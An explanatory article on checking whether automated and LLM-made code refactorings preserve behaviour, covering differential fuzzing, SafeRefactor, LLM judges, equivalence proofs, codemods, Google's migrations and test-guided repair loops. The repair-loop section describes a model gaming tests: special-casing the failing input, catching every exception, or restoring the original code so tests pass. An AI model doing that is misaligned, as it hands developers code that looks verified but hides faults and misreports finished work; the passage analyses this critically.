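A reviewer can notice a fault that no test covers. In *Refactoring Practices in the Context of Modern Code Review* (2021), a study at Xerox, reviewers mainly worried about whether refactored code still behaved correctly, and they tended to inspect it like any other change. But 37.5% of the developers struggled to review refactorings promptly, and 25% had trouble understanding how the programmer had carried them out.

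Reviewers are especially likely to miss a changed word in a moved block, like the `continue` that caused the outage at sketch.dev. When a 40-line block moves to another file, the diff marks all 40 lines as added, even if 39 are exact copies, so the changed line doesn't stand out. A reviewer who reads only the new copy may find nothing wrong, because `continue` can look sensible in a loop.

Git's `--color-moved` option shows moved lines in a separate color, so a line that changed during the move appears as an ordinary addition. The option helps less if a language model has reworded much of the block.

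A diff also leaves out unchanged code that the edit affects. When a renamed field captures a reference in another file, the line that now means something different does not appear in the diff. Gheyi and colleagues found a similar problem when they gave GPT-5.4 only the diffs of 44 refactorings that IntelliJ IDEA had made in real Java projects. The model answered "unknown" for 18 of them, mainly because the diffs did not show all the callers, subclasses and imports that might depend on the old code. The researchers point out that human reviewers face the same difficulty.

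### Differential fuzzing

Anyone checking a refactoring has an advantage over most testers, because the old version of the program already produces the expected results. Differential fuzzing uses those results. A program called a fuzzer generates many inputs, and a script runs both versions on each one and compares the outputs.

Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, define a measure called Eq@DFuzz. For an original program *C*, a refactored program *C′* and a set *I* of generated inputs,

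*Eq@DFuzz(C, C′)* = 1 if *C(i) = C′(i)* for every *i* in *I*, and 0 otherwise.

The set *I* contains 2,000 inputs for a single function and 1,000 for a whole program, and one mismatch gives a score of 0. The inputs also have to be valid, because a difference on an unsorted list may not matter if the function expects a sorted one. The researchers therefore used rules about valid inputs that GPT-4 had inferred and people had checked in an earlier project.

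Researchers asked six models to refactor the reference solutions to 364 Python problems from three public collections. Each model received every solution twice, once with a request to simplify it and once to make it faster. The prompts told the models to return the original if they could not edit it safely. This produced 4,368 refactorings. The researchers removed those that timed out or did not compile. Of the 3,538 that remained, 933 (26.4%) gave a different output from the original for at least one input.

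| Model | Refactorings that were not equivalent |
|---|---|
| Codestral | 35.1% |
| StarChat2 | 34.2% |
| CodeLlama | 26.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 22.0% |
| Olmo-3 | 21.7% |
| GPT-4o | 18.6% |

The rate was 32.1% for APPS, a collection of whole programs, and 22.1% and 25.3% for the two collections of single functions. Both requests led to rates of about 26%, although making code faster usually requires deeper changes.

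All six models are much weaker than current ones. The measure also counts any mismatch, and Dristi and Dwyer did not examine the mismatches individually, so some may be trivial, such as a different last digit in a decimal number. However, the rates leave out edits that did not compile and faults that the generated inputs did not trigger.

How likely the fuzzer is to miss a fault depends on how many inputs trigger it. If the fault affects a share *p* of the generated inputs, and the fuzzer picks each input independently, then the probability that *n* inputs all miss it is

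*(1 − p)ⁿ*.

Testing a refactoring on 2,000 random inputs misses a fault that affects one input in 1,000 about 14% of the time. It misses a fault that affects one in 10,000 about 82% of the time, and it will almost certainly miss one that depends on a single value of a 32-bit number. Many fuzzers improve these odds by favoring inputs that reach new parts of the code.

Fuzzing is harder outside small, self-contained programs. If a program uses the clock or random numbers, its output can differ between two runs of the same version. Comparing returned values also misses changes in what a program writes to a database or sends by email. To catch those changes, the script has to record the writes and emails too, and it needs a safe copy of the database to run against.

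### What a passed test suite means

Dristi and Dwyer checked 933 faulty refactorings against the tests that came with each problem. The tests missed 202 of them, or 21.7%. The share was similar in all three collections of problems, even though APPS averages 21.2 tests per problem and the other two average 7.7 and 3.0. Dristi and Dwyer suggest that many of the additional tests in APPS check the same paths through the code. The programs in APPS are also more complicated, which may have offset the benefit of more tests.

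A programmer whose edit has just passed all its tests needs a different figure, which is the chance that the edit is still wrong. Suppose that all 2,605 equivalent refactorings pass their tests. Together with the 202 faulty ones, 2,807 refactorings pass, and

202 / 2,807 ≈ 7.2%

of those are wrong. Passing the tests therefore lowers the chance of a fault from 26.4% to about 7%. If some equivalent versions failed their tests, the share of wrong ones among those that passed would be slightly higher.

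The result depends both on the tests and on whoever made the edit. If a share *f* of edits is faulty and the tests miss a share *m* of the faulty ones, then the share of passing edits that are wrong is

*f m / (f m + 1 − f)*.

If 5% of edits were faulty and the tests missed 21.7% of those, about 1.1% of the passing edits would be wrong. If 26.4% were faulty and the tests missed 80% of those, 22% of the passing edits would be wrong, which is hardly better than having no tests. Tests could plausibly miss that many faulty edits in a project where they exercise only a fifth of the refactored code.

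### Generated tests for unchanged methods

SafeRefactor is a tool that applies a similar idea to Java classes. Soares and colleagues used it to find the behavior changes in their generated programs. It works in four steps:

1. It compiles the refactored program and reports any errors.
2. It lists the methods that have the same full name, parameter types, return type, modifiers and declared exceptions in both versions.
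3. It runs Randoop, a test generator, which creates random sequences of calls to those methods for a set time, two seconds by default.
4. It runs the generated tests on both versions and reports a behavior change if any result differs.

For example, SafeRefactor caught a bug in Eclipse's Pull Up Method refactoring. Eclipse moved a method `m` from class `B` to class `A` and changed `super.k()` to `this.k()`. As a result, `test`, a method in `B` that calls `m`, returned 2 instead of 1. SafeRefactor generated 78 tests, and 64 of them passed on the original program but failed on the refactored one because of this change.

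None of these tests called `m` directly. The move changed the method's full name from `B.m` to `A.m`, so `m` was not on SafeRefactor's list of matching methods. SafeRefactor found the fault only because `test` was on the list and called `m`. Renaming a method or adding a parameter to it also keeps it off the list, so the tool can't directly test the methods whose signatures the refactoring changed.

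Soares and colleagues argue that a changed method does not contribute to the program's overall behavior if no unchanged method calls it. This is reasonable for a self-contained program but not for a library, whose users will switch to the method's new name and expect the old results. The researchers considered matching each changed method with its old version but thought this would not be worthwhile for testing refactoring engines. A refactoring engine could supply the matches because it has the old and new name or location of each method it renames or moves.

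Even in the study's tiny programs, the generated tests don't run much of the code. For Rename Class, they ran an average of 54% of the statements in programs refactored by Eclipse and 67% in programs refactored by the newer version of JRRT, an experimental engine. SafeRefactor also handles only sequential programs, so it can't be relied on to detect a lost `synchronized` keyword, which matters when two threads run at once.

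SafeRefactor can also raise what some developers consider false alarms, because it assumes that outside code may call any public method. JRRT's developers count only calls from the program and its own tests. By that standard, the Pull Up Method edit is correct as long as neither calls `test` on an object of class `B`.

### Language models as judges

A language model can compare two versions of a program without running either. Gheyi and colleagues gave models the code before and after each of their 226 faulty refactorings. The models had to classify each edit as correct, as causing a compile error, or as changing behavior. An answer of changed behavior counted only if the model also wrote a test that gave different results on the two versions.

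| Model | Compile errors recognized | Behavior changes recognized | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 144 of 185 | 38 of 41 | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 174 of 185 | 38 of 41 | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 176 of 185 | 38 of 41 | 94.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 185 of 185 | 40 of 41 | 99.6% |

An earlier study by Gheyi and colleagues (2025) used a different set of bugs, and its best model detected 84.3% of the faulty edits.

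The researchers call the totals accuracy, but the 226 cases include no correct refactorings, so, as they acknowledge, accuracy here is the same as recall and doesn't measure false alarms. A program that always answered "compile error" would score 81.9%, slightly more than GPT-OSS-20B. A compiler can also find compile errors without a model. The Java compiler rejects `(flag ? 1 : 2).byteValue()` because a plain `int` has no methods, but in all five of its attempts, GPT-5.4 approved an edit that produced this expression.

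The 41 behavior changes are a better measure of what a model adds, and the models did well on them. However, the programs average only 10.8 lines, and the bug reports go back to 2005, so the models may have seen some of them in training. The results also depend on settings. GPT-5.4 recognized only 58.5% of the behavior changes when the researchers set its temperature, which controls randomness, to zero.

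To measure false alarms, the researchers gave the models 50 correct refactorings of small programs. GPT-OSS-20B wrongly rejected seven. GPT-5.4, allowed to reason for longer than in the main experiment, rejected two. With only 50 cases, GPT-5.4's long-run false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. It supported both false alarms with tests that used reflection to access a field. The researchers did not count such differences, but they would affect a program that relies on reflection.

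Oliveira and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B judge the diffs of 217 refactorings that Rope had made in TextBlob, taking the majority of three answers for each. A Python developer with ten years of experience judged the same diffs and decided that 64 of them changed behavior. The model found about 58 of those 64, a recall of 91%. It also raised about 29 false alarms, so its precision, the share of its alarms that were right, was 67%.

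The researchers grouped similar failures, traced the 64 faulty edits to 13 distinct bugs, and reported them to Rope's developers. The developers accepted 12 and treated the thirteenth, which involved inlining Python's special method `__new__`, as a feature request. The judge was therefore useful for finding bugs, even though a third of its alarms were wrong. Its precision and recall are less certain because they depend on one person's judgment and because 52 of the 64 faulty edits came from a single refactoring, Inline Method.

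A stronger model matched the expert's judgments less often. GPT-5.2 Thinking flagged all 64 faulty edits, but also 133 of the 153 that the expert considered correct. By the expert's standard, its precision was 32%, while rejecting every edit would have given 29%. But many of its flags were reasonable. When Rope deleted the public method `upper`, the model flagged the edit because outside code might call the method. The expert had approved the edit because the diff showed no such calls. Settling the disagreement would require checking the rest of the project and knowing whether outside callers count.

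### Why a good judge can be wrong most of the time

Precision also depends on how common faults are. Suppose a team makes 10,000 automated edits, of which 1.4% are faulty. Gligoric and colleagues measured this failure rate for Eclipse, and it is used here only as an illustration. The team's judge catches 90% of the faulty edits and wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones.

| | Judge rejects | Judge accepts | Total |
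|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty edits | 126 | 14 | 140 |
| Correct edits | 493 | 9,367 | 9,860 |
| Total | 619 | 9,381 | 10,000 |

Only 126 of the 619 alarms, or about 20%, point to a real fault. The judge rarely flags a correct edit, but correct edits outnumber faulty ones 70 to 1. If 26.4% of the edits were faulty, as in the study by Dristi and Dwyer, 87% of the same judge's alarms would point to a real fault.

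The judge may still save work, because the team inspects 619 edits instead of 10,000 and only about one in 670 of the accepted edits is faulty. The team can cut false alarms further by requiring a test with each rejection, as Gheyi and colleagues did, and running it on both versions. If the results differ, the team has a concrete case to examine. If they don't, the alarm may be false, or the model may have found a real fault but written a poor test for it.

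### Proofs of equivalence

Tests and fuzzing sample a program's behavior, whereas verification covers a whole set of inputs. Bounded verification covers every input up to a chosen limit, such as every list of up to five whole numbers between −8 and 7, which is about 1.1 million lists. Tools usually translate the original and refactored code into logical formulas rather than run each case, then use a program called a solver to search for an input on which the two versions differ. If the solver proves that there is none, no fault remains within the limit, but a list of six numbers could still expose one.

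Full verification proves that the two versions agree on every permitted input, provided it describes the programming language accurately. For example, the midpoint formulas `low + (high - low) / 2` and `(low + high) / 2` agree in Java for all array positions up to one billion, so bounded verification with that limit would find no difference. A full proof that treated `low` and `high` as ordinary whole numbers would also succeed, even though the second formula fails in Java when the sum exceeds the largest `int`. A full proof attempt must include Java's `int` limit to expose the fault.

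Language models have begun to write such proofs. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) presents Trivet, which checks the changes that the compiler toolkit LLVM makes when it optimizes code. For each change, a model helps write either a proof or a counterexample in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Lean then checks every step and rejects any proof that contains a mistake. A proof can cover numbers of one size, such as 32 bits, or of all sizes. Trivet handles code without loops and some code with loops, including cases that Alive2, the leading solver-based tool, cannot handle in practice. *Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification* (2026) similarly has models prove that two functions in the language Haskell return the same result for every input.

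These checks can also raise false alarms, because an attempt to prove two programs equivalent may fail even when the edit is correct. In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, Mandiga and Li (2026) made 532 small edits to Lean programs and tried to prove each result equivalent to the original with a fixed series of automatic methods.

| Edit | Attempted | Proved equivalent |
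|---|---|---|
| Store the result under a name before returning it | 181 | 180 |
| Move the whole body into a helper function | 179 | 178 |
| Swap two operands, as in `a + b` to `b + a` | 122 | 50 |
| Reverse a condition and swap its branches | 32 | 32 |
| Move one branch into a helper function | 18 | 18 |

Nearly all the unproved swaps were in recursive functions, which call themselves. Proving two such functions equivalent often takes induction. Suppose one version computes the sum of a list as *first + total(rest)* and the other as *total′(rest) + first*. Both return 0 for an empty list. If they agree on the rest of a list, they also agree on the whole list, because the order of addition does not matter. They therefore agree on lists of every length. The automatic methods usually could not construct such an argument, so the missing proofs are not evidence that the swaps were wrong.

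Some programs already have a proof that they meet a written specification. Mandiga and Li found that rechecking this proof after a refactoring often fails even when the program's behavior hasn't changed. They reran existing proofs, unchanged, on edited programs that they had proved equivalent to the originals, so every failure was a false alarm. When an edit had moved code into a helper function, only 4.3% of the human-written proofs still worked, as did 13–27% of the proofs written by three specialized models. Many of the failures were easy to fix. Among those that the researchers judged suitable for a simple repair, changing a single name fixed 51 of 54 human-written proofs and 58 of 85 model-written ones.

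Refactored code can be proved to meet its specification and still behave differently from the original, because a specification may allow several behaviors. For example, it may require a function to sort customers by age without fixing the order of customers of the same age. A refactoring could then reverse that order without invalidating the proof.

These programs are far simpler than most software. Their median length is one line for those with human-written proofs and eight for the others. The specialized models found a valid proof for only 14–16% of the original programs in five attempts, but they are small and much weaker than the best models of late 2026. A bigger obstacle for everyday Java or Python is that the proof has to describe everything the program interacts with, including its files, its database and the frameworks that call it. If the description omits reflection, renaming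 a class could be proved safe even though a settings file still uses the old name.

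## Can unsafe refactorings be prevented or repaired?

A tool can prevent an unsafe edit by refusing it or by changing the surrounding code to make the edit safe. It can also make the edit first and repair it if a check fails. These approaches differ in what they guarantee and in which faults remain.

| Design | What it guarantees | Main cost | Faults that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine with strict preconditions | Every edit meets the conditions the engine checks | Refuses some harmless edits | Dangers without a condition, bugs in the editing code |
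| Engine that preserves name bindings | Every name keeps its declaration, apart from intended changes | A full analysis of names and access rules | Changed order of statements, reflection |
| Model proposes, engine executes | The edit is as safe as the engine | Loses edits the engine does not support | The engine's own bugs |
| Model writes a codemod | The same rule applies everywhere | Somebody has to check the rule | A wrong rule repeats its fault at every match |
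| Repair guided by tests | The final version passes those tests | Repeated model calls and test runs | Everything the tests miss |
| Removal of unrequested edits | None | More model calls, and some working patches break | Faults in the requested edit |

### Harmless edits that engines refuse

An engine that refused every request would never break a program, so a safety record means little without a count of the harmless edits refused. Mongiovi, Gheyi and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Overly Strong Preconditions in Refactoring Engines*, looked for such refusals in three steps:

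1. A generator produces small Java programs, and the engine tries to refactor each one.
2. If the engine refuses, the researchers' tool switches off the check behind the error message and tries again, until the engine makes the edit.
3. SafeRefactor looks for a change in behavior. If it finds none, the check was too strict.

An evaluation of ten refactorings per engine, using 154,040 programs, found 15 overly strong preconditions in Eclipse and 15 in JRRT, the experimental engine. Eclipse's developers had confirmed 47% of the ones in Eclipse when the paper appeared. Because SafeRefactor relies on tests, a few of these preconditions may guard against rare faults that its tests missed.

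Mongiovi and colleagues also cite Vakilian and Johnson's finding that programmers would rather have an engine make a doubtful edit than refuse it, even if they have to fix some problems by hand. That preference makes more sense for compile errors than for silent behavior changes, so an engine could reasonably be stricter about mistakes the compiler would not catch.

### Renaming with locked names

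*On Preserving the Behavior in Software Refactoring* (2021), a review of research on this problem, credits Schäfer and his coauthors with showing that an engine's checks can let captured names through and still forbid renamings that only need a small adjustment. Schäfer and colleagues built JRRT to make the adjustment itself. The method is easiest to follow on the constructor whose parameter `newX` a programmer wants to call `x`:

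```java
class A {
    int x;
    A(int newX) { x = newX; }          // rename newX to x
}
```

1. **Lock.** The engine gives every declaration a unique label and replaces each name with a direct link to its declaration. The assignment becomes, in effect, `field#1 = parameter#2`.
2. **Edit.** The engine renames the parameter to `x`. The links use labels rather than names, so they still lead to the same declarations.
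3. **Unlock.** The engine turns each link back into ordinary Java by looking for a name that leads to the right declaration from that position. For `parameter#2`, plain `x` works. For `field#1`, plain `x` would now find the parameter, so the engine adds a qualifier and writes `this.x`.

The result is `this.x = x`. If Java has no way of writing the reference, the engine refuses the edit.

The same method handles overloads. In another example, a class has one constructor without parameters and one that takes a `long`. A refactoring gives the first constructor an `int` parameter. The existing call `new A(23)` would now match the `int` version more closely, so JRRT rewrites it as `new A((long) 23)` to keep calling the `long` version. Eclipse and IntelliJ IDEA both missed this change.

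JRRT can also widen a method's access so that a subclass in a different package still overrides it. The wider access can make a method in another class override it too, in which case JRRT has to refuse the move.

To test the method, Schäfer and colleagues ran JRRT on the renaming tests that Eclipse's developers had written. They left out tests that did not apply or that needed features JRRT lacked, which left 568. JRRT gave the expected result in 452 of them. In the other 116, Eclipse was supposed to refuse the renaming, but JRRT could do it, often by adding a qualifier.

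The researchers then had JRRT try to pull up every eligible method in 20 Java programs with about a million lines of code. It rejected 23,577 of 28,281 attempts (83%). In Apache Tomcat, a web server, it rejected all but two of 4,398, most often because the move might change the order in which fields receive their initial values. Most of these edits would have been pointless anyway, because the researchers chose methods indiscriminately. Of the 4,704 edits that went through, about half required widening access somewhere in the code, and 24% required adjusting a name. The researchers checked only that the edited programs compiled, so the experiment does not show how many kept their behavior.

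Existing engines completed few of the edits for which JRRT had adjusted both names and access. The researchers repeated 100 of these edits by hand in Eclipse and IntelliJ IDEA. Eclipse completed three, refused 91 and produced code that did not compile in six. IntelliJ IDEA completed 22, refused 76 and failed on two. The sample favors JRRT because it contains only edits that JRRT had completed. The engines also date from around 2010.

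Preserving what names refer to is only part of preserving behavior. Pelsmaeker and colleagues, who extend the method beyond Java, point out that a tool also has to analyze the order in which statements run and how values pass between them. Schäfer and colleagues exclude programs that look up names by reflection. The refactoring engine can also have bugs. Soares and colleagues found ten in the 2011 version of JRRT that change the behavior of refactored programs.

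### Letting an engine carry out a model's idea

Engines need a programmer to choose the edit. Language models can make that choice. In the 2024 study by Liu and colleagues, three experienced developers rated 63.6% of ChatGPT's solutions as equal to or better than those of human experts, although some solutions were unsafe. RefactoringMirror tries to keep the ideas and discard the unsafe code:

1. The model receives the original file and writes a refactored version.
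2. A detection tool, ReExtractor, compares the two versions and lists the refactorings it recognizes, such as "Extract Variable".
3. RefactoringMirror works out the details of each one, such as the variable's name and the expressions it replaces.
4. IntelliJ IDEA applies these refactorings to the original file. Nothing else from the model's version survives.

If the model renamed a method and also dropped a `null` check, the final version would have the new name and the old check.

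The researchers tried RefactoringMirror on the 22 unsafe solutions from ChatGPT and Gemini, which contained 35 refactorings. According to three experts who inspected the results, it avoided all the bugs. The paper says that RefactoringMirror "identified and reapplied 94.3%" of the refactorings, but that figure is the share identified, 33 of 35. It reapplied 32, or 91.4%. Of the three it did not reapply, ReExtractor missed two, and IntelliJ IDEA did not support the third, which replaced an `if` statement with a conditional expression.

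Twenty-two cases are too few to establish a low failure rate. RefactoringMirror also inherits the engine's bugs, such as IntelliJ IDEA's faulty extraction of `pattern.length()`, and loses any restructuring that the engine does not offer. Liu and colleagues suggest showing the user both versions when a restructuring would be lost.

### Codemods written by models

When the same change is needed in thousands of places, a model can write a codemod, a program that makes the change, instead of editing each place itself. *Don't Transform the Code, Code the Transforms* (2024) proposed giving a model a few examples of code before and after a change and asking it to write the codemod. Ordinary software then runs the codemod, so the model can't drop a branch in one file while editing the others correctly. A reviewer can study one short program instead of thousands of edits.

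The difficulty is finding a rule that is general enough but not too general. Suppose a project replaces `pause`, which takes milliseconds, with `sleep`, which takes seconds:

| Rule | Effect on `pause(500)` | Effect on `pause(2000)` |
|---|---|---|
| `pause(500)` → `sleep(0.5)` | Correct | No change |
| `pause(X)` → `sleep(0.5)` | Correct | Wrong: waits half a second |
| `pause(X)` → `sleep(X / 1000)` | Correct | Correct |

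All three rules fit an example that contains only `pause(500)`. The first leaves work undone, which is easy to notice if the project deletes `pause`. The second silently changes the program wherever the delay was not 500.

*Code Transformation Rule Synthesis using LLMs* (2026) tested three models on writing code transformation rules in three languages. The rules were usually valid, and many worked in several places, but they tended to be too specific. Rules for correcting a single misused call were much easier to write than rules for changing whole functions or for migrations spanning several statements.

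*SPELL* (2026) gives the model less freedom. The model supplies examples of a migration, such as moving encryption code from one Python library to another, and SPELL validates them. A conventional algorithm then compares the examples and saves what they have in common as a pattern. An agent refines these patterns and combines them into a script. The scripts were correct in 61.6% of cases on the first attempt, so somebody still has to test each script before running it on a whole codebase.

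### Large migrations at Google

Google has described using a different design, in which the model edits the code directly and a series of checks filters the results. Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues (2025) explain in *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* that fixed rules had not worked well because the code varied so much.

One project changed ID numbers from 32 to 64 bits before the company ran out of them. This is not strictly a refactoring, because the programs now accept larger numbers, but their behavior for existing IDs should stay the same. An earlier migration of a single ID by hand had taken about two years. Ziftci, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google*, describe a system that finds uses of an ID in a company-wide code index, then the uses of those uses, up to five steps away. A model edits each file, and the system discards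 the result if any of these checks fails, starting with the cheapest:

1. The model returned a complete answer.
2. The edit changed more than spaces and line breaks.
3. The new file parses and differs in structure from the old one.
4. The model, shown both versions, says that the change was necessary.
5. The code compiles.
6. The existing tests pass.

Developers then read every change, and the owners of the code approve it.

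The paper's toy example shows how code can compile and still be wrong. A function reads the first bit of an ID by shifting the ID 31 places. A 64-bit ID needs a shift of 63, but the old line still compiles because the function already accepts 64-bit numbers. Only a test with a suitably large ID could expose the mistake, so the model's instructions also called for large IDs in the tests.

Over 12 months, three developers completed 39 such migrations with 595 code changes. The model generated 74.45% of these changes, but people edited more than half of those before submitting them. The developers estimated that the system halved the time needed, but they had helped shape it, so their estimate may be generous.

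Nikolov and colleagues report that in most of the ID changes, an engineer had to undo at least some of the model's edits. A simpler migration, from an old version of the Java test library JUnit to a newer one, went more smoothly. It covered 5,359 files in three months, and engineers committed about 87% of the generated code unchanged. They limited the number of changes per week because reviewers could not keep up.

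A third migration replaced the Joda time library. A Joda interval includes its starting moment but not its end, and the model's instructions included a warning to preserve this behavior. Losing this kind of edge case is a typical error, and here it could cause an event at exactly midnight to be counted twice or not at all. The system sometimes missed connections that a dependency injection framework had created between components, as refactoring engines also do.

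These figures measure accepted code and saved time. They don't show how many faults reached users.

### Repairing an edit until its tests pass

RefactorAssist, by Cordeiro and colleagues, tries to repair StarCoder2 refactorings that did not compile or failed a test. Its first stage applies fixed rules without calling a model. It restores deleted imports, adds a missing bracket if one is enough, and corrects simple type errors.

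If the tests still fail, a loop begins:

1. A tool extracts the error, the name of the failed test and the approximate location from the logs.
2. Another tool lists the differences between the original and refactored code.
3. A second model, such as GPT-4o, explains the cause and suggests a fix.
4. StarCoder2 rewrites the file, with instructions to keep the edit small.
5. RefactorAssist compiles the project and runs the tests linked to the refactored code. It stops if they pass or after ten rounds.

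The best configuration gave these results:

| Stage | Refactorings that pass |
|---|---|
| Original output | 68.4% |
| After the fixed rules | 80.3% |
| After one round of the loop | 85.1% |
| After three rounds | 89.7% |
| After ten rounds | 94.2% |

The fixed rules left 19.7% of the refactorings failing, and the loop repaired 70.8% of those:

80.3 + 0.708 × 19.7 ≈ 94.2.

The final figure was 93.4% with code retrieved from elsewhere in the project. The explanation mattered more, since the loop repaired only 39.7% of the remaining failures without it. StarCoder2 still repaired 23.6% when it received only the list of differences, so some of the gain probably comes from trying again.

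The fixed rules alone removed more than a third of the failures. They would probably do less for current models.

### What a repair loop cannot see

The loop gets information only from errors and failed tests, so it has no reason to correct a fault that causes neither. It may also repair the tested case and nothing else. Recall the function that returns a user's saved setting, which a refactoring shortened to `saved or default`. Suppose a test with a saved value of 0 fails, and a model repairs the function like this:

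```python
def setting(saved, default):
    if saved == 0:
        return saved
    return saved or default
```

The test now passes, but a user who deletes an email signature still gets the default one back.

A repair can also create new faults. If a test fails because of an unexpected exception, a model might catch every exception at that point, which would also hide errors caused by a full disk or a lost connection. RefactorAssist's instructions allow the model to change a public signature if the failure requires it. Recompiling would expose broken callers within a Java project, but not those outside it. A model could also pass the tests by restoring the original code, so a repair system should check that the refactoring is still there.

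Repeated attempts make such faults more likely among the repaired edits. Suppose each round has a 20% chance of producing a correct version and a 5% chance of producing a wrong version that passes the tests. The loop accepts the first version that passes, so the share of wrong versions among those it accepts is

0.05 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 20%.

More rounds don't change the share of passing repairs that are wrong. They only let more edits pass, about 94% after ten rounds. If first attempts were correct 75% of the time and wrong but passing 5% of the time, only about 6% of those that passed would be wrong. Repaired edits therefore deserve a closer check than edits that passed immediately, for example by differential fuzzing with inputs that the model was not given during the repair.

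### Removing edits that nobody requested

RefUntangle, by Tian and colleagues, revises patches in which agents have mixed refactorings with other changes. RefactoringMiner first lists the refactorings in the patch. A language model then judges whether each one is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. The model writes a new patch, keeping the necessary and safe refactorings, repairing those that are necessary but unsafe, and removing the rest.

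The researchers applied this to patches that the model had flagged and that had not already solved their issue.

| Model | Patches | Compiled before | Compiled after | Newly broken | Newly passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 476 | 94 (19.75%) | 141 (29.62%) | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 370 | 70 (18.92%) | 174 (47.03%) | 6 | 16 |

Averaged over the two rows, the compilation rate rose from 19.34% to 38.33%, which is the paper's main result. Most of the newly compiling patches still did not solve the issue.

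The evaluation left out successful patches, so the method may be less safe than it looks in real use, where nobody knows in advance which patches are good. Of the patches that compiled before the method was applied, 6% with DeepSeek and 9% with Gemini no longer compiled afterwards. If the method damaged good patches at a similar rate, it could lose more solved issues than it gained. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from removing refactorings, since a model that rewrites a broken patch may also fix other mistakes.

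### Commits, small steps and releases

It is simpler to keep refactoring out of other changes from the start. In the study by Tian and colleagues, patches with tangled refactorings were less likely to compile, although that does not prove that separating them would help. A separate refactoring commit is also easier to check, because any difference between the old and new outputs points to a fault. When a commit also adds a feature, somebody has to decide which differences are intentional.

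Some evidence also supports refactoring in small steps. In *SWE-Refactor*, GPT-5.1-Codex did much better on tasks with one refactoring than on those that combined two. Google's engineers split the Joda migration into groups of files that reviewers could handle. Where a migrated component met an old one, they inserted functions to convert between the two time formats. This lets engineers merge each group separately, but the conversion functions are extra code that can have its own faults.

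A staged release gives a new version to a small share of users or servers first. Ziftci and colleagues used slow releases for two of their 39 migrations, each of which touched about 400 files and could affect several teams. They did so partly because their search for uses of an ID stops after five steps and can miss some. Staged releases work best for faults that trigger an alert, such as crashes. They may miss a wrong figure in a report or a fault too rare to occur among the first users.

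The value of a staged release depends on being able to restore the previous version. None of these studies measured how much easy reversal helps, but a separate refactoring commit is easier to undo than one that also contains a feature customers already use. But undoing the commit does not undo its effects on stored data. If a renamed field has made a program save `givenName` instead of `firstname`, the restored version will not find the first names of users saved in the meantime. The team can avoid this by having the new version keep writing `firstname` until they no longer need to be able to go back.
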